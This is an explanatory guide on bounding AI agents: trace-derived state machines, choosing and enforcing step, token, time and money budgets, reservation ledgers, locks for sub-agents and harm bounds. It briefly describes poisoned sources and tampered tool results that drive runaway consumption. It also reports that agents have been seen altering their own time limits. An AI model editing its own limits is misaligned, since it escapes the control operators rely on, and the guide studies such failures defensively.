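Their method first replaces each message in a trace with a label for the kind of activity, such as the name of the tool the agent called. It arranges the label sequences in a tree, where traces share a path until their labels differ. It then merges all points in the tree that follow the same activity. If an agent searches, edits and searches again, for example, the two searches become one state, and the path becomes a loop. Finally, the method drops any transition that occurs only once in the dataset, unless it is the only transition out of its state.

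The resulting machines had a matching transition for at least 99.7 percent of the activities in traces held back from the construction. On the eight datasets where the researchers tested this, the machines also rejected all randomly generated sequences and at least 99.9 percent of shuffled real ones, so the high match rate doesn't come from accepting any sequence. On a customer-service benchmark, one machine built from the traces of four language models fitted each model's traces perfectly. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that, within those tasks, the harness shapes the pattern of activity more than the model does.

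Knowing the current state also makes the next activity easier to predict. Across five datasets, it reduced the average uncertainty from 2.44 bits to 0.93, slightly less than that of a fair coin toss. At 0.93 bits per activity, a run of ten activities has about 2^9.3, or 630, typical sequences. This is the strongest evidence here that agents' everyday behaviour is much simpler than the nominal counts suggest.

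The number of states is small, however, because the method always produces one state per activity label plus a starting state, and the researchers used between 6 and 42 labels. For the coding agent SWE-agent, their model had 25 states, while one built with an older learning method, RPNI, had 59,510 when they stopped it after two minutes. Neither number is the size of the agent's real state space, because both methods use only the labels and not the contents of the messages.

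If the shop labelled each of the refund agent's steps by its command, the method would produce six states, and a refund after a refused request for approval would look the same as one after a granted request. Labelling steps by command and result would separate the two cases and give at most 21 states. But each state would still identify only the latest step, so if the agent messaged the customer between the approval and the refund, the machine's state would no longer show whether staff had approved anything. The 440-state record keeps that fact for as long as it matters, because its designer started from the question about unapproved refunds.

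A machine built from traces also omits behaviour that nobody has observed. Cho and colleagues note that it describes the observed traces, not the process that generated them, and that no method can identify that process from examples of behaviour alone. By their formula, about 693 traces give a 95 percent chance of seeing all 51 of SWE-agent's transitions, if each appears in at least 1 percent of traces. For transitions that appear in one trace in a million, it would take about 7 million traces. The formula also assumes that traces are independent and that future runs resemble past ones, but a new tool or an attacker can make future runs different.

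Even a transition that appears in the data may be missing from the machine. Suppose the shop labels steps by command, and its logs contain only one run in which the agent's first command was a refund. Since other runs began differently, the method would discard that transition as a one-off, and the finished machine would have no direct path from the start to a refund.

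## Choosing budgets for steps, tokens, memory, time and money

Any step limit makes a run finite, whether it is ten or ten million, so an operator's choice of number depends instead on how much the agent's normal work needs, what a runaway run would cost, and what state an interruption would leave the task in.

### What each type of budget catches

A runaway agent may retry a failing command, follow new leads endlessly, reason at great length within a single step, wait for a reply that never comes, or fill a disk with notes. Each type of budget stops some of these behaviors early and others late or never.

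| Budget | What it measures | What it stops | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Passes through the loop | Repeated retries, endless follow-ups | One step with very long reasoning or hundreds of tool calls |
| Tool calls | Individual calls | Many searches requested at once | Long reasoning without tools |
| Tokens | Text read and written | Long reasoning, growing contexts | Waiting, harmful commands that need little text |
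| Money | Usage that has a price | Heavy use of expensive models | Models without a listed price, free actions such as sending email |
| Time | Seconds worked or elapsed | Slow or stuck tools | A burst of fast or parallel spending |
| Memory | Size of the context and stores | Growing notes and queues | A loop that overwrites the same data |

A memory budget also needs a rule for what happens when the agent reaches the cap. If the harness rejects new notes, the agent keeps its old information but can't record anything more. If the harness deletes the oldest notes instead, the agent may lose an instruction that still applies.

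OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software security risks, uses the term "unbounded consumption" for applications that do not properly limit a language model's use of resources. SC Media reports that this risk rose from tenth place in OWASP's 2025 list for language model applications to sixth in 2026. The security firm Forcepoint simulated one scenario from the list, in which a research agent consults a poisoned source that keeps returning more "related topics". An agent without limits made 500 calls, which cost $10 at an assumed 2 cents each, and stopped only when the simulation ended. A second agent made one call. It had a call budget, a limit on how deep it could follow leads and an automatic stop for excessive branching, so the simulation does not show how much the call budget alone contributed.

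Forcepoint also describes a short prompt that asks the model to question its own reasoning from every possible angle before answering. The model can then use up a large token allowance in one reply. A step budget counts that reply as one step, so the harness also needs a cap on the length of each reply.

### Names and defaults in the main frameworks

Frameworks count different things, even when their settings sound alike. LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents as graphs of connected functions, counts super-steps. Each super-step runs all the functions due at the same moment, in parallel if there are several. LangChain gives a default limit of 25 for the JavaScript version, and LangChain's *recursion_limit* gives the same default for the general setting in its core Python library.

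In the forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a developer, nirgi, asked how a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls could stay under a limit of 50. A reply explained that each model call takes one super-step and each round of tool calls takes another, however many calls the round contains. The run therefore used only about 35 super-steps. By this count, a limit of 25 allows a simple agent about 12 model calls. Some add-ons take super-steps of their own, so installing one can reduce the number of model calls the same limit allows.

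OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a limit on turns, each of which is one model call and the tool calls it requests. An OpenAI release note gives the default as 10 and adds an option to switch the limit off. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* lists a turn limit and a spending limit for the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on Claude. Neither limit has a default. Anthropic advises developers to allow one more turn than the tool calls need, because otherwise the run ends without a final answer.

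Strands Agents, another toolkit, offers optional limits on turns, output tokens and total tokens. Docker's *Budget* describes optional limits on money, tokens and working time for Docker's agent. Working time excludes time the agent spends waiting for the user.

| Framework | Setting | Default |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph for JavaScript | `recursionLimit` | 25 super-steps |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | `max_turns` | 10 turns |
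| Claude Agent SDK | `max_turns`, `max_budget_usd` | No limit |
| Strands | `turns`, `output_tokens`, `total_tokens` | No limit |
| Docker's agent | `max_cost`, `max_tokens`, `max_time` | No limit |

LangChain also provides separate limits for model calls and tool calls, both off by default. When an agent reaches the model-call limit, *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* ends the run unless the developer asks for an error instead. According to LangChain, the run continues by default after the agent reaches the tool-call limit. The agent can then keep calling the model, so the developer still needs another limit to end the run.

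### The cost of a growing context

Because the harness resends the conversation at every step, the cost of a run grows faster than its length. If each step adds g tokens and the model rereads all the earlier ones, step k reads k × g tokens. Over n steps, the model reads

g × (1 + 2 + … + n) = g × n(n + 1)/2 tokens.

If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 × 5,050, or 10.1 million, tokens over 100 steps, although the conversation is only 200,000 tokens long by then. Over 50 steps it reads 2.55 million, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the tokens read. A budget of B tokens allows about √(2B/g) steps, where g is the number of tokens each step adds. When g is 2,000, one million tokens allow 31 steps, and ten million allow only about 100.

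In OWASP's 2026 figures, quoted by SC Media, the cost per turn rises from roughly $0.001 on the first turn to about $0.50 by turn 100. That is a 500-fold increase, whereas the formula makes step 100 only 100 times as expensive as step 1. The two agree if the first turn is unusually short. For example, a question of 400 tokens followed by steps that add 2,000 tokens each gives a factor of 496. If the cost rises steadily, the whole session costs about $25, but a limit on the size or price of a single request would not stop it, because no turn costs more than about 50 cents.

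Caching and compaction reduce the cost. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed and cached. Compaction limits how much the model reads. If the harness keeps the context below c tokens, the model reads at most c × n tokens over n steps. With a ceiling of 50,000 tokens, it would read fewer than 5 million tokens over the 100 steps in the example.

An operator who sets a token budget also has to know whether it counts tokens again each time the model rereads them. Docker's limit adds up the input and output of every call. Anthropic's task budgets count each token only once, when Claude first reads or writes it. The difference is small in Anthropic's example of a three-turn security audit, where about 20,820 tokens are sent and 19,000 are counted. The 100-step example would use over 10 million tokens by Docker's count and 200,000 by Anthropic's.

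Docker's sample configuration sets the limit at 100,000 tokens. If each step adds 2,000 tokens and the model rereads the full context every time, nine steps read 90,000 tokens. Docker checks the total only between turns, so the tenth step would still run and bring the total to 110,000.

### Picking the number

Anthropic recommends running a representative sample of tasks without a task budget and recording the tokens each one uses. The developer then sets the first budget at the 99th percentile, the amount that 99 percent of tasks stay within, and tests higher and lower values. This advice is for Anthropic's advisory budgets, but the same method works for a hard limit on steps, time or money. For a hard limit, the operator should add some margin and use the figures from successful runs, since failed runs may have continued for a long time without making progress.

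The sample runs still need an emergency limit, but it has to be generous. If the harness stops any test run that reaches 30 steps, no successful run in the data will be longer than 30, and the limit will seem well chosen. The sample also has to be large. With 100 runs, there is a 37 percent chance that all of them are shorter than the true 99th percentile. It takes 299 runs to reduce that chance to 5 percent.

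A limit at the 99th percentile stops one in every hundred runs that would have succeeded. For an agent that would otherwise complete 10,000 tasks a month, that is 100 tasks. Whether a higher limit is worthwhile depends on what the extra steps cost and how many more runs would succeed with them. Suppose each extra step costs 50 cents, and finishing a task the agent abandons takes $20 worth of a person's time. Ten more steps cost at most $5 per unfinished run, so they pay for themselves if at least a quarter of those runs then succeed. If each step costs 2 cents, only one in a hundred needs to succeed.

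However, the damage an agent does may matter more than what it costs to run. An agent that keeps emailing customers does damage that has little to do with its token use, so the email tool may need a much lower limit than the whole run.

Operators should treat a run that reaches its limit as a failure and find out why. LangChain advises developers who did not expect many iterations to look for an infinite loop, but notes that complex graphs can reach the default limit naturally. If the operator just raises the limit after every stop, real loops become more expensive and harder to notice. The reply to nirgi suggests basing the limits on model and tool calls on what the product needs, and setting `recursionLimit` to five to ten times the length of the longest legitimate run, so that it stops only a bug.

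Test reports can hide these stops. Docker's evaluation tool records budget stops separately from test results, and its sample output includes a run that passed but exceeded its budget. An operator who looks only at the pass rate would miss that stop. A budget that the model can see may cause a less visible failure. According to Anthropic, Claude may decline a task, reduce its scope or stop early if the stated budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding. These runs don't appear in a count of budget stops because the harness didn't stop them.

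### Whether agents keep to a budget they can see

Telling a model how much of its budget remains could, in principle, let it plan its work and finish on time, but only if it can estimate what the task still needs. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *BAGEN* with five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, on a box-pushing puzzle, information searches, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They first recorded complete runs without a budget constraint. They then showed each model its own runs, cut off after each turn, and asked it either to give lower and upper estimates of the resources still needed or to declare the task impossible.

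All 20 pairings of model and task produced more underestimates than overestimates. On runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget, and warnings came only in the final fifth. Models that did better at the task did not always estimate better. On software repairs, Opus 4.7 succeeded in 71.9 percent of runs and GPT-5.2 Instant in 57.8 percent, but Opus 4.7's estimated range contained the true remaining cost only 30.3 percent of the time, compared with 44.3 percent for GPT-5.2 Instant.

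Stopping a run when the model declared the task impossible still saved between 28 and 64 percent of the tokens spent on failed runs, but it lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Lin and colleagues also trained a smaller model to make these estimates. Its accuracy at judging whether a task was feasible rose from 25.5 to about 90 percent, but its predicted ranges for resource use were right at most 47 percent of the time.

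Agents also have trouble dividing a budget between tasks. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models sets of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. Each set had one shared budget, equal to either 20 or 80 percent of what the model used without a limit. The study also ran each problem alone at several budget levels, five times per level, and used the results to calculate the best way to divide the shared budget. This division solved more problems than the model's own in 71 of 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and tool access, and tied in the other.

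The calculation uses hindsight that no agent has, so part of the gap is unavoidable. But even an equal split, with a sixth of the budget for each problem, did better than three of the six models at the 80 percent level without tools. That comparison somewhat favors the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any recorded attempt succeeded within its share. At the 20 percent level, the models most often missed solvable problems because they had used the budget on others, while at 80 percent they more often stopped after partial progress.

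A larger allowance may therefore go unused. Liu and colleagues (2025), who developed BATS, a budget-aware method for search agents, found that allowing more tool calls did not by itself improve results, according to *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026). Telling large models their total and remaining budget could help them use the extra calls better, when combined with strategies for planning and checking the work.

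Lamb and colleagues tested whether training can teach this skill directly. They used two small Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, mainly on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents complete requests by writing Python code over many turns. The prompts stated the total and remaining budget at every turn, in tokens, tool calls or steps, but the untrained models still struggled to succeed within it.

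The researchers then compared eleven training objectives. Those that penalised overspending substantially improved both success within the budget and how often agents stayed within it without being cut off. The improvements also held for budget sizes not used in training and on a second benchmark. No objective was best on every measure. A fixed score of −1 for any overspending generally gave the best compliance, because it made even a failure within the budget better than a success outside it. The highest success rate at a given budget most often came from a penalty that grew smoothly with the amount overspent.

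Training makes agents less likely to exceed their budgets, but a hard limit has to hold in every run. A budget stated in the prompt is only text, and a poisoned web page can add text that encourages the model to continue. The harness therefore needs its own counter. Stating the budget in the prompt is still useful because it gives the agent a chance to finish in an orderly way before the counter stops it.

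Anthropic suggests combining its task budgets with `max_tokens` for a hard cap, but `max_tokens` limits the output of a single request, not the whole loop. With `max_tokens` set to 128,000, as in Anthropic's sample code, 100 requests could still produce 12.8 million tokens, so the harness also needs a limit on the number of requests or their total cost.

### What a stopped run leaves behind

A limit can stop an agent between two changes that belong together. A coding agent might rename a function in only six of the ten files that use it. The refund agent might tell a customer that the money is on its way, then reach its tenth step before issuing the refund. Or it might issue the refund but stop before adding the note that records it for the next run.

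Frameworks protect the conversation better than the work. In Strands, the harness checks its limits before each model call and lets any tools the model has already requested finish. The developer can then resume from the saved messages. But the agent may have stopped after renaming only half of a program's functions, and resuming won't fix the program unless the agent also gets more steps.

Cancelling an agent from outside, such as with a timer, is less orderly. Strands discards a partly written reply and skips tool calls that have not started. A tool that has started may run to completion, and a remote server may keep working after the agent stops. The operator then has to check whether a payment, for example, went through before retrying it.

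LangGraph raises an error when a run exceeds its limit, and the caller gets no partial result unless the developer has saved or streamed the state. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* describes a counter of remaining steps that the graph can check to finish in time. OpenAI's toolkit lets the developer supply a fallback answer, such as a request to narrow the task. From this prewritten answer, the user learns that the run stopped, but not which changes the agent had already made.

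A harness can reserve part of the budget for finishing. In the tool-using half of *R³-Bench*, an agent that had used up its actions could do no more work on the problems but could still submit its answers. A deployed agent could have a similar first limit, after which the harness allows only commands that complete or undo what the agent has begun. A second limit would end the run unconditionally. Ordinary software can also prevent some half-finished changes. The shop could combine the refund and its note in one command that does both or neither, and a coding agent can work on a copy of the program that the harness discards if the run does not finish.

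### Why results under one budget do not carry over to another

An agent's success rate is specific to the budget it was tested under. If a task takes at least 60 steps, every agent will fail it under a 50-step limit. The same applies to things the operator does not want the agent to do. An agent that cannot break into a server within 50 steps may succeed within 500.

A larger budget often helps, but BATS and *R³-Bench* suggest that how much it helps depends on how the agent uses it. An operator therefore has to measure success at several budget levels, as Wang and colleagues did for single problems. Their response curves show the success rate at each level.

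If the model cannot see its limit, one set of long runs is enough to draw such a curve. Up to step 50, a run with a limit of 100 proceeds just as it would with a limit of 50, so the operator only has to count how many runs have succeeded by each step. Suppose that of 200 runs, 120 have succeeded by step 50 and 150 by step 100, when 20 have failed and the limit stops the other 30. The success rate is 60 percent at 50 steps and 75 percent at 100. If the runs had continued to step 200, the rate would have been between 75 and 90 percent, but the operator cannot narrow that range from these data.

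This shortcut fails if the model sees its remaining budget, because that number may change the model's behavior from the first step. An agent that narrows a task when it has 50 steps may attempt the whole task when it has 500, so the operator needs separate runs for each stated budget.

Tests also have to match the budget the agent can use in practice. Strands resets its counters on every call, so a 50-step test may understate what an agent can do when a user types "continue" three times and so allows it 200 steps.

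## Enforcing budgets across every loop and sub-agent

The proofs and counts so far assume that the budget holds. The refund agent always stops, and has only 440 possible records, because the harness never lets it take an eleventh step. If a loop escapes the limit, or two sub-agents can each use the same remaining budget, these results no longer apply. An operator has to find every loop and every place that uses the budget, and make sure a reliable counter limits each one.

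### Limits that cover the whole loop

A limit stops a loop only if it is checked each time the loop repeats. Suppose the refund agent's look-up command queries the order database and tries again whenever the query fails. If the database is down, the command retries forever during the first step, and the agent never reaches its ten-step limit. Or suppose a second model checks the refund agent's work, and the software reruns the agent until the checker accepts the result. The software can rerun the agent any number of times, even though each run stops within ten steps.

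*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this requirement bound coverage. A limit covers a loop only if it constrains the repeated path or the code that decides whether to repeat it. An exit that depends on the model's output is not enough, even if it works every time in testing.

The paper's main example comes from a public project called Bisheng. It contains a wrapper for models from the Chinese company Moonshot, which is code that lets a framework call them in the same way as any other model. The wrapper has its own loop. If the model requests a web search, the wrapper adds the request and a reply to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating this until the model stops requesting tools. The code includes a break command, but it ends only a smaller loop inside the main one. Nothing limits the number of rounds or the total time, and the prompt grows with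 every round.

The framework counts all of this as one model call that has not yet returned, so its step count would not rise even if the wrapper made hundreds of calls. LangGraph's step limit likewise does not count the iterations of a loop inside a single function, because the whole function counts as one super-step.

### Searching public code for uncovered loops

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a program that looks for uncovered loops in Python code without running it. It first reads a project's files and records the loops, model calls, tool calls, growing lists, exits and limits. It also includes descriptions of eight frameworks, because in many agents the framework decides which function runs next and the project's own code contains no visible loop. For example, if a LangGraph project connects its tools back to its model, IAL-Scan records that connection even though no line of the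 project calls the model a second time.

The program then joins these items into a graph, with arrows for calls, transitions between functions, retries and returns to the start of a loop. A loop appears in the graph as a group of points that can all reach one another, or as a point with an arrow back to itself. For each loop, the program checks three things:

- whether a run of the agent can reach it
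- whether it repeats a costly action, such as a model call, or keeps adding to stored data
- whether a fixed limit covers it

A loop becomes a candidate if a run can reach it, it does resource-intensive or growing work, and it has no such limit. A language model, GPT-5.5, then screens the candidates and can only remove them.

The study covered 6,549 public repositories of agent applications, containing 33 million lines of Python. Code analysis found 340 candidate failures in 264 projects, and screening reduced them to 74 reports. Two researchers read the code behind each report and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The other six loops had effective limits, but the code set them indirectly, for instance through a counter outside the loop.

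Of the 68 failures, 17 were retries without a limit, 16 were tool-call loops like the one in Bisheng, and 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on turns. In one project, a planner asks the model for a plan until it can read the reply and the plan passes a check, so the loop continues as long as the model repeats the same formatting mistake. When the model returns an empty reply, an assistant published by NVIDIA adds an instruction to produce real output and calls the model again, with no limit on attempts.

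A confirmed failure means the code allows an endless loop, not that a user has experienced one. The 47 projects are 0.7 percent of those searched, but the true share is probably higher. When the researchers checked loops that two other AI-based methods had flagged, they found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed. It also handles only Python and eight frameworks.

The screening is another weak point. In three runs on the same 340 candidates, it kept 68, 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures. Skipping it would keep all 68, but people would have to read every candidate. That is a lot of work across 264 projects, but it averages little more than one candidate per project, so an operator checking a single system could reasonably skip the screening.

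### A catalogue of overruns

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification. The system had no budget or stop condition, and the exchange went unnoticed for eleven days and cost $47,000.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents from 21 agent frameworks and related projects, dated between 2023 and 2026. Each is a public GitHub issue in which a user describes a reproducible overrun. In the most expensive, a user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. Another 47 entries document related problems, mostly budget features that maintainers admitted were missing or broken, or that users had requested.

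To find them, Khan started with agent projects that had at least 1,000 stars on GitHub. He kept those that offered a budget setting or had an issue about runaway costs in its title, and searched their issues for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". Of 167 candidates, 110 met his criteria. He sorted them into eight types:

| Type of failure | Entries |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
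| Missing or wrong cost figures | 22 |
| Growing contexts | 13 |
| Growing storage | 13 |
| No budget feature, or one that does not work | 12 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently ignores | 6 |
| Images and other media that use unexpectedly many tokens | 6 |

A second rater classified the entries independently. Khan measured agreement between the two raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.837 for the four basic labels (fixed bug, unfixed bug, feature request and statement by a maintainer) but only 0.44 for the eight types of failure. The raters often disagreed on the type because an incident fitted more than one, so the counts in the table are rough. They did not score the separate division into 63 incidents and 47 other entries, so the kappa of 0.837 does not directly support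 the count of 63.

The catalogue shows that the same kinds of failure recur in software that different teams wrote independently. It cannot show how common overruns are, because Khan chose projects partly for having such problems and nobody knows how many runs went well. It also omits closed products and incidents that users never reported publicly.

### Reserving the cost before each call

A token or money budget that covers every loop can still be exceeded if the harness checks it too late. Ye and Tan point out that the exact cost of a model call is available only when the call returns. If the harness adds up the costs afterwards and stops the run once the total passes the limit, the last call can push the total over. In one of their tests, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it.

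Khan ran a retry task 30 times under each of five common arrangements, with a 2-cent cap. All five exceeded the cap in every run. Three limited steps or turns, which does not limit spending, and the other two tracked spending but checked it only after each call. Khan's own software library, which checks spending before each call, never exceeded the cap.

A sound method sets aside the highest possible cost in advance, much as a hotel blocks a deposit on a guest's card and later charges the actual bill. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, describe this for a gateway, a part of the harness through which all model and tool calls must pass. For a model call, it works as follows:

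1. The gateway estimates the most the call can cost. It counts the tokens in the complete request, including tool descriptions and earlier messages, and adds a safety margin and the maximum length of the reply.
2. It reserves that amount from the available balance. If the amount does not fit, it refuses the call.
3. It records the reservation permanently and sends the request.
4. When the reply arrives, it settles the account by charging the actual cost and returning the rest to the balance.

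Suppose a run has a cap of 100,000 tokens and has used 70,000. The next request has 18,000 tokens and allows a reply of up to 8,000, so the gateway reserves 26,000 and leaves 4,000 available. The reply is only 1,500 tokens long, so the gateway charges 19,500 and returns 6,500, bringing the balance to 10,500. If the following request requires reserving 28,000, the gateway refuses it, and the run ends with 10,500 tokens unspent.

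The cap holds because of a simple equation that is true at every moment:

H = S + P + A.

H is the cap, S is the amount already settled, P is the amount reserved for calls in progress, and A is what remains available. (Chen and colleagues divide A among several accounts, which does not change the argument.) Reserving moves tokens from A to P, and the gateway allows it only if A is large enough. Settling moves the tokens the call used from P to S and returns the rest of the reservation to A. If no call uses more than its reservation, none of the three amounts can become negative, so S cannot exceed H.

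Sometimes the connection breaks after the gateway has sent a request, and the gateway cannot tell whether the provider processed it. If the gateway returned the reserved tokens to the balance, a retry could spend them again. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a design for a software layer that runs and supervises agents, charges the full reservation in such cases unless a better measurement is available.

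An estimate that is too high never breaks the cap, but it ends runs early. Khan found that his default method, which estimates tokens from the length of the request in bytes, reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, although the median was 2.5. Counting the tokens exactly brought the reservation close to the actual cost but delayed each call by about one to two seconds. In a trial with 40 small tasks and a cap of 5 cents, the default method allowed 22 tasks and refused 18, although only 4.04 cents were spent.

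### Two sub-agents and one balance

Reservations matter even more when several agents share a budget. Suppose a parent agent has $1.00 left and starts two sub-agents at the same time. Each is about to make a call that costs 80 cents, and the harness checks the balance before each call but reserves nothing.

1. The first sub-agent's check reads a balance of $1.00 and allows the call.
2. The second sub-agent's check also reads $1.00, because the first call is still in progress, and allows the call.
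3. Both calls finish, and the harness records 80 cents for each.

The total is $1.60, although each call passed its check. Ten sub-agents could spend $8.00 in the same way. Programmers call this error a race because the result depends on which operation happens first. It is especially likely with language models because the gap between checking the budget and recording the spending lasts as long as the model call, often several seconds.

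Khan reproduced the race with three sub-agents, each making one call. Each call had an estimated maximum cost of 31 thousandths of a cent and an actual cost of 23 thousandths. He ran each arrangement 30 times.

| Arrangement | Cap | Calls allowed | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Shared counter with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Budget split into three equal parts | 60 | 0 | 0 |
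| Budget split into three equal parts | 100 | 3 | 69 |

Without a lock, the sub-agents exceeded the cap in all 30 trials. Khan set the model's temperature to zero, which made the trials nearly identical, so they show how the race condition works but not how often it occurs in real systems.

A lock lets only one sub-agent at a time check the balance and reserve from it. With a cap of 60, the first of three sub-agents reserved 31, and the harness refused the other two because only 29 remained. Splitting the budget equally also kept spending within the cap, but each sub-agent received only 20, which was too little for a call, although the undivided 60 would have been enough for at least one. With a cap of 100, each received 33, and all three calls went ahead.

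Khan also varied the cap and found that the version without a lock overspends exactly when the three calls together cost more than the cap. A team that tests with a generous budget will therefore miss the error, which may appear only when someone lowers the budget or adds sub-agents.

### Budgets that a program cannot copy

A lock protects the budget only if programmers use it everywhere the code spends money. Khan's library is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value, and it uses this tracking to prevent the program from copying a budget. Spending from a budget or splitting it uses up the old value and produces new ones, so a parent agent cannot give the same budget to two sub-agents or keep using it after dividing it. Khan translated the faulty shared counter into Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected all three.

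The compiler checks only who owns the budget. Ordinary arithmetic enforces the cap at run time, and a correct counter can do this just as well. Khan found that with a single agent, a four-line Python counter using the same estimates also stayed within the cap in all 30 runs. With several agents, a correctly locked counter also stayed within the cap. The library therefore mainly helps teams that write in Rust and run several agents on one budget. None of the 21 projects in the catalogue is written in Rust, so for most existing agents the practical remedy is a locked counter that reserves budget in advance.

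### Passing a budget from parent to child

When agents can create sub-agents, the harness needs a rule for dividing budgets at every level. In Ye and Tan's framework, the sub-agents' combined budgets cannot exceed their parent's. The parent typically reserves 10 to 15 percent for coordination and unexpected costs, and agents that finish early return their unused budget.

They tested the rule on a team of three research agents with a total budget of 100,000 tokens and found no violation in 50 trials. But in the same experiment, one agent used 56,000 tokens instead of 40,000. Dividing the budget correctly does not keep each agent within its share if the monitor checks only between calls. In a small comparison, Khan used the framework to check the expected cost before every call, and it kept to the cap just as well as his own library and a locked counter did.

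*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), a Python library that controls which tools an agent may use at each point, subtracts whatever a parent agent gives to a child from the parent's budget. If the parent has a limit on tokens, tool calls or dollars, the child must have one too. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 100 tokens that gave a child −50 would have ended up with 150. Version 0.0.4 fixed this. Sikaroudi's experiments tested whether agents got a customer's confirmation before changing a booking, so they don't show how well the budgets work.

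Zhang's design counts each operation against the budgets of the agent that performs it and all of that agent's ancestors. Under such a scheme, a parent with 100,000 tokens could give each of three children a limit of 50,000. The children still could not use more than 100,000 in total, because their use also counts against the parent's budget. This avoids the waste that Khan saw with fixed shares, but some children may use up the common budget before another reaches its own limit.

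A child may also gain extra budget by failing, if every retry or replacement starts with a new budget. The same problem arises for a series of runs that share a store. Chen and colleagues prevent this by fixing the list of subtasks before the run begins. Each subtask receives its budget once, and retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask does not renew it. Recovery after failures draws on a separate pool that all subtasks share and that is never refilled, and the number of recovery attempts is limited.

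They tested the system on simulated customer-service tasks in which an attacker had tampered with tool results, and compared it with an agent that had the same list of subtasks but lacked these controls. When the attacker inserted 512 kilobytes of repetitive text into a result, the controls reduced token use by 77 percent, from 912,800 tokens, and the success rate fell by only 3 percentage points. Against repeated insertions that stayed in the context, the controls reduced token use by 23 percent at the highest intensity, but the success rate fell from 57 to 43 percent. Against false error messages, they reduced token use by only 5 percent. Without an attack, the two agents succeeded about equally often.

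Much of the remaining success came from the recovery pool. The agent completed 55 to 64 percent of tasks under attack with the pool, but only 21 to 31 percent without it. An operator who sets strict limits for subtasks should therefore reserve part of the total budget for recovery. The method also requires someone to define the subtasks in advance, which is easier for refunds or bookings than for open-ended research.

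### Costs that the harness cannot see

The guarantee fails if a call can cost more than its reservation. According to Khan, this can happen with reasoning models, which generate hidden text before they answer. Providers charge for this text, which can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer, and Khan reports that the usual cap on output length does not limit it. Operators should check this for each model they use, because a cap that includes the hidden text prevents the overrun. If the cap excludes it, Khan recommends using the provider's own controls on reasoning and adding the maximum amount of reasoning to each reservation.

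Settling also depends on the provider's usage figures, and the harness may never receive the final figure if it cancels a reply partway through. In a simulation, Khan found that if a provider reported only half of the true usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded the cap. If it reported a fifth, all of them did, by an average of 138 percent. Comparing the ledger with the actual bill after every three calls reduced the average excess to 23 percent. An operator who does not trust the usage figures can also treat every reservation as fully spent, which makes the cap independent of those figures but ends runs sooner.

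A token ledger also does not cover tools that do not use a model, so Chen and colleagues set separate limits on the number of tool calls, their duration, and the size of their results.

### Where to keep the counter

The agent must not be able to change the counter, the limit or the clock. If any of these is in a file the agent's tools can edit, the budget is part of the agent's persistent store, and no proof can treat it as fixed. Researchers have seen agents alter their own time limits. The harness should therefore keep its records in a separate process, under an account whose files the agent's tools cannot change. The harness can still let the agent read its remaining budget.

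Even a protected counter cannot enforce a budget if the agent can spend money without going through it. In the design by Chen and colleagues, the platform controls the credentials for models and tools, so the agent cannot bypass the gateway. Every sub-agent must use the gateway too, because the ledger would not record calls from a program with its own access to a model. Zhang similarly places the checks where an operation reaches a file, a network or a model. A check in the code around one tool can miss the same operation when the agent performs it with another tool.

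If the harness runs on several servers, they need a shared ledger, because a lock on one server does not stop another from spending the same balance. Khan's library works only within a single process.

Many providers also let customers set a spending limit for a whole account or workspace. The provider enforces it on its own servers, so it can still work if the harness has a bug or an agent gets around the gateway. But the limit covers all agents and sub-agents together, so if one uses it up, the others stop too. It works best as a backstop, set somewhat above what all the agents together should need.

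## What a budget proves by itself and how hard it is to prove more

An enforced budget guarantees a few things whatever the model does, even if an attacker controls every word it reads. Proving anything more requires examining what the agent can do before the budget runs out. That examination may take anywhere from seconds to longer than the age of the universe, depending on the question and on how much of the agent the proof has to cover.

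### Guarantees from the budget alone

An agent with a budget of T steps stops after at most T steps, provided each step finishes. If the harness reserves the highest possible cost of each call in advance, the run also costs no more than its cap. The agent takes at most T actions if each step contains only one. In frameworks that allow several tool calls per step, T has to count calls instead of steps for this limit to hold.

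The limit on actions also limits harm. Let h be the most additional harm that any single action can do in any configuration. The total harm of a run is the sum of what its actions add, so

total harm ≤ T × h.

The value of h has to allow for every configuration because the same action can be harmless in one and harmful in another. Sending an email usually does no damage, but an agent that has just read the customer list could send it to a stranger. For the email command, h is therefore the harm of the worst email the agent could ever send.

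The formula is useful when each action can do only a little harm. Suppose the refund agent can do harm only by paying refunds, and the harness rejects any refund above $50. A ten-step run can then cost the shop at most $500, even if an attacker controls the model. If the harness also allows only one refund per order, the limit falls to $50. This limit applies to each run, so a shop with 300 orders a day could still lose $15,000 a day and may want a daily cap as well.

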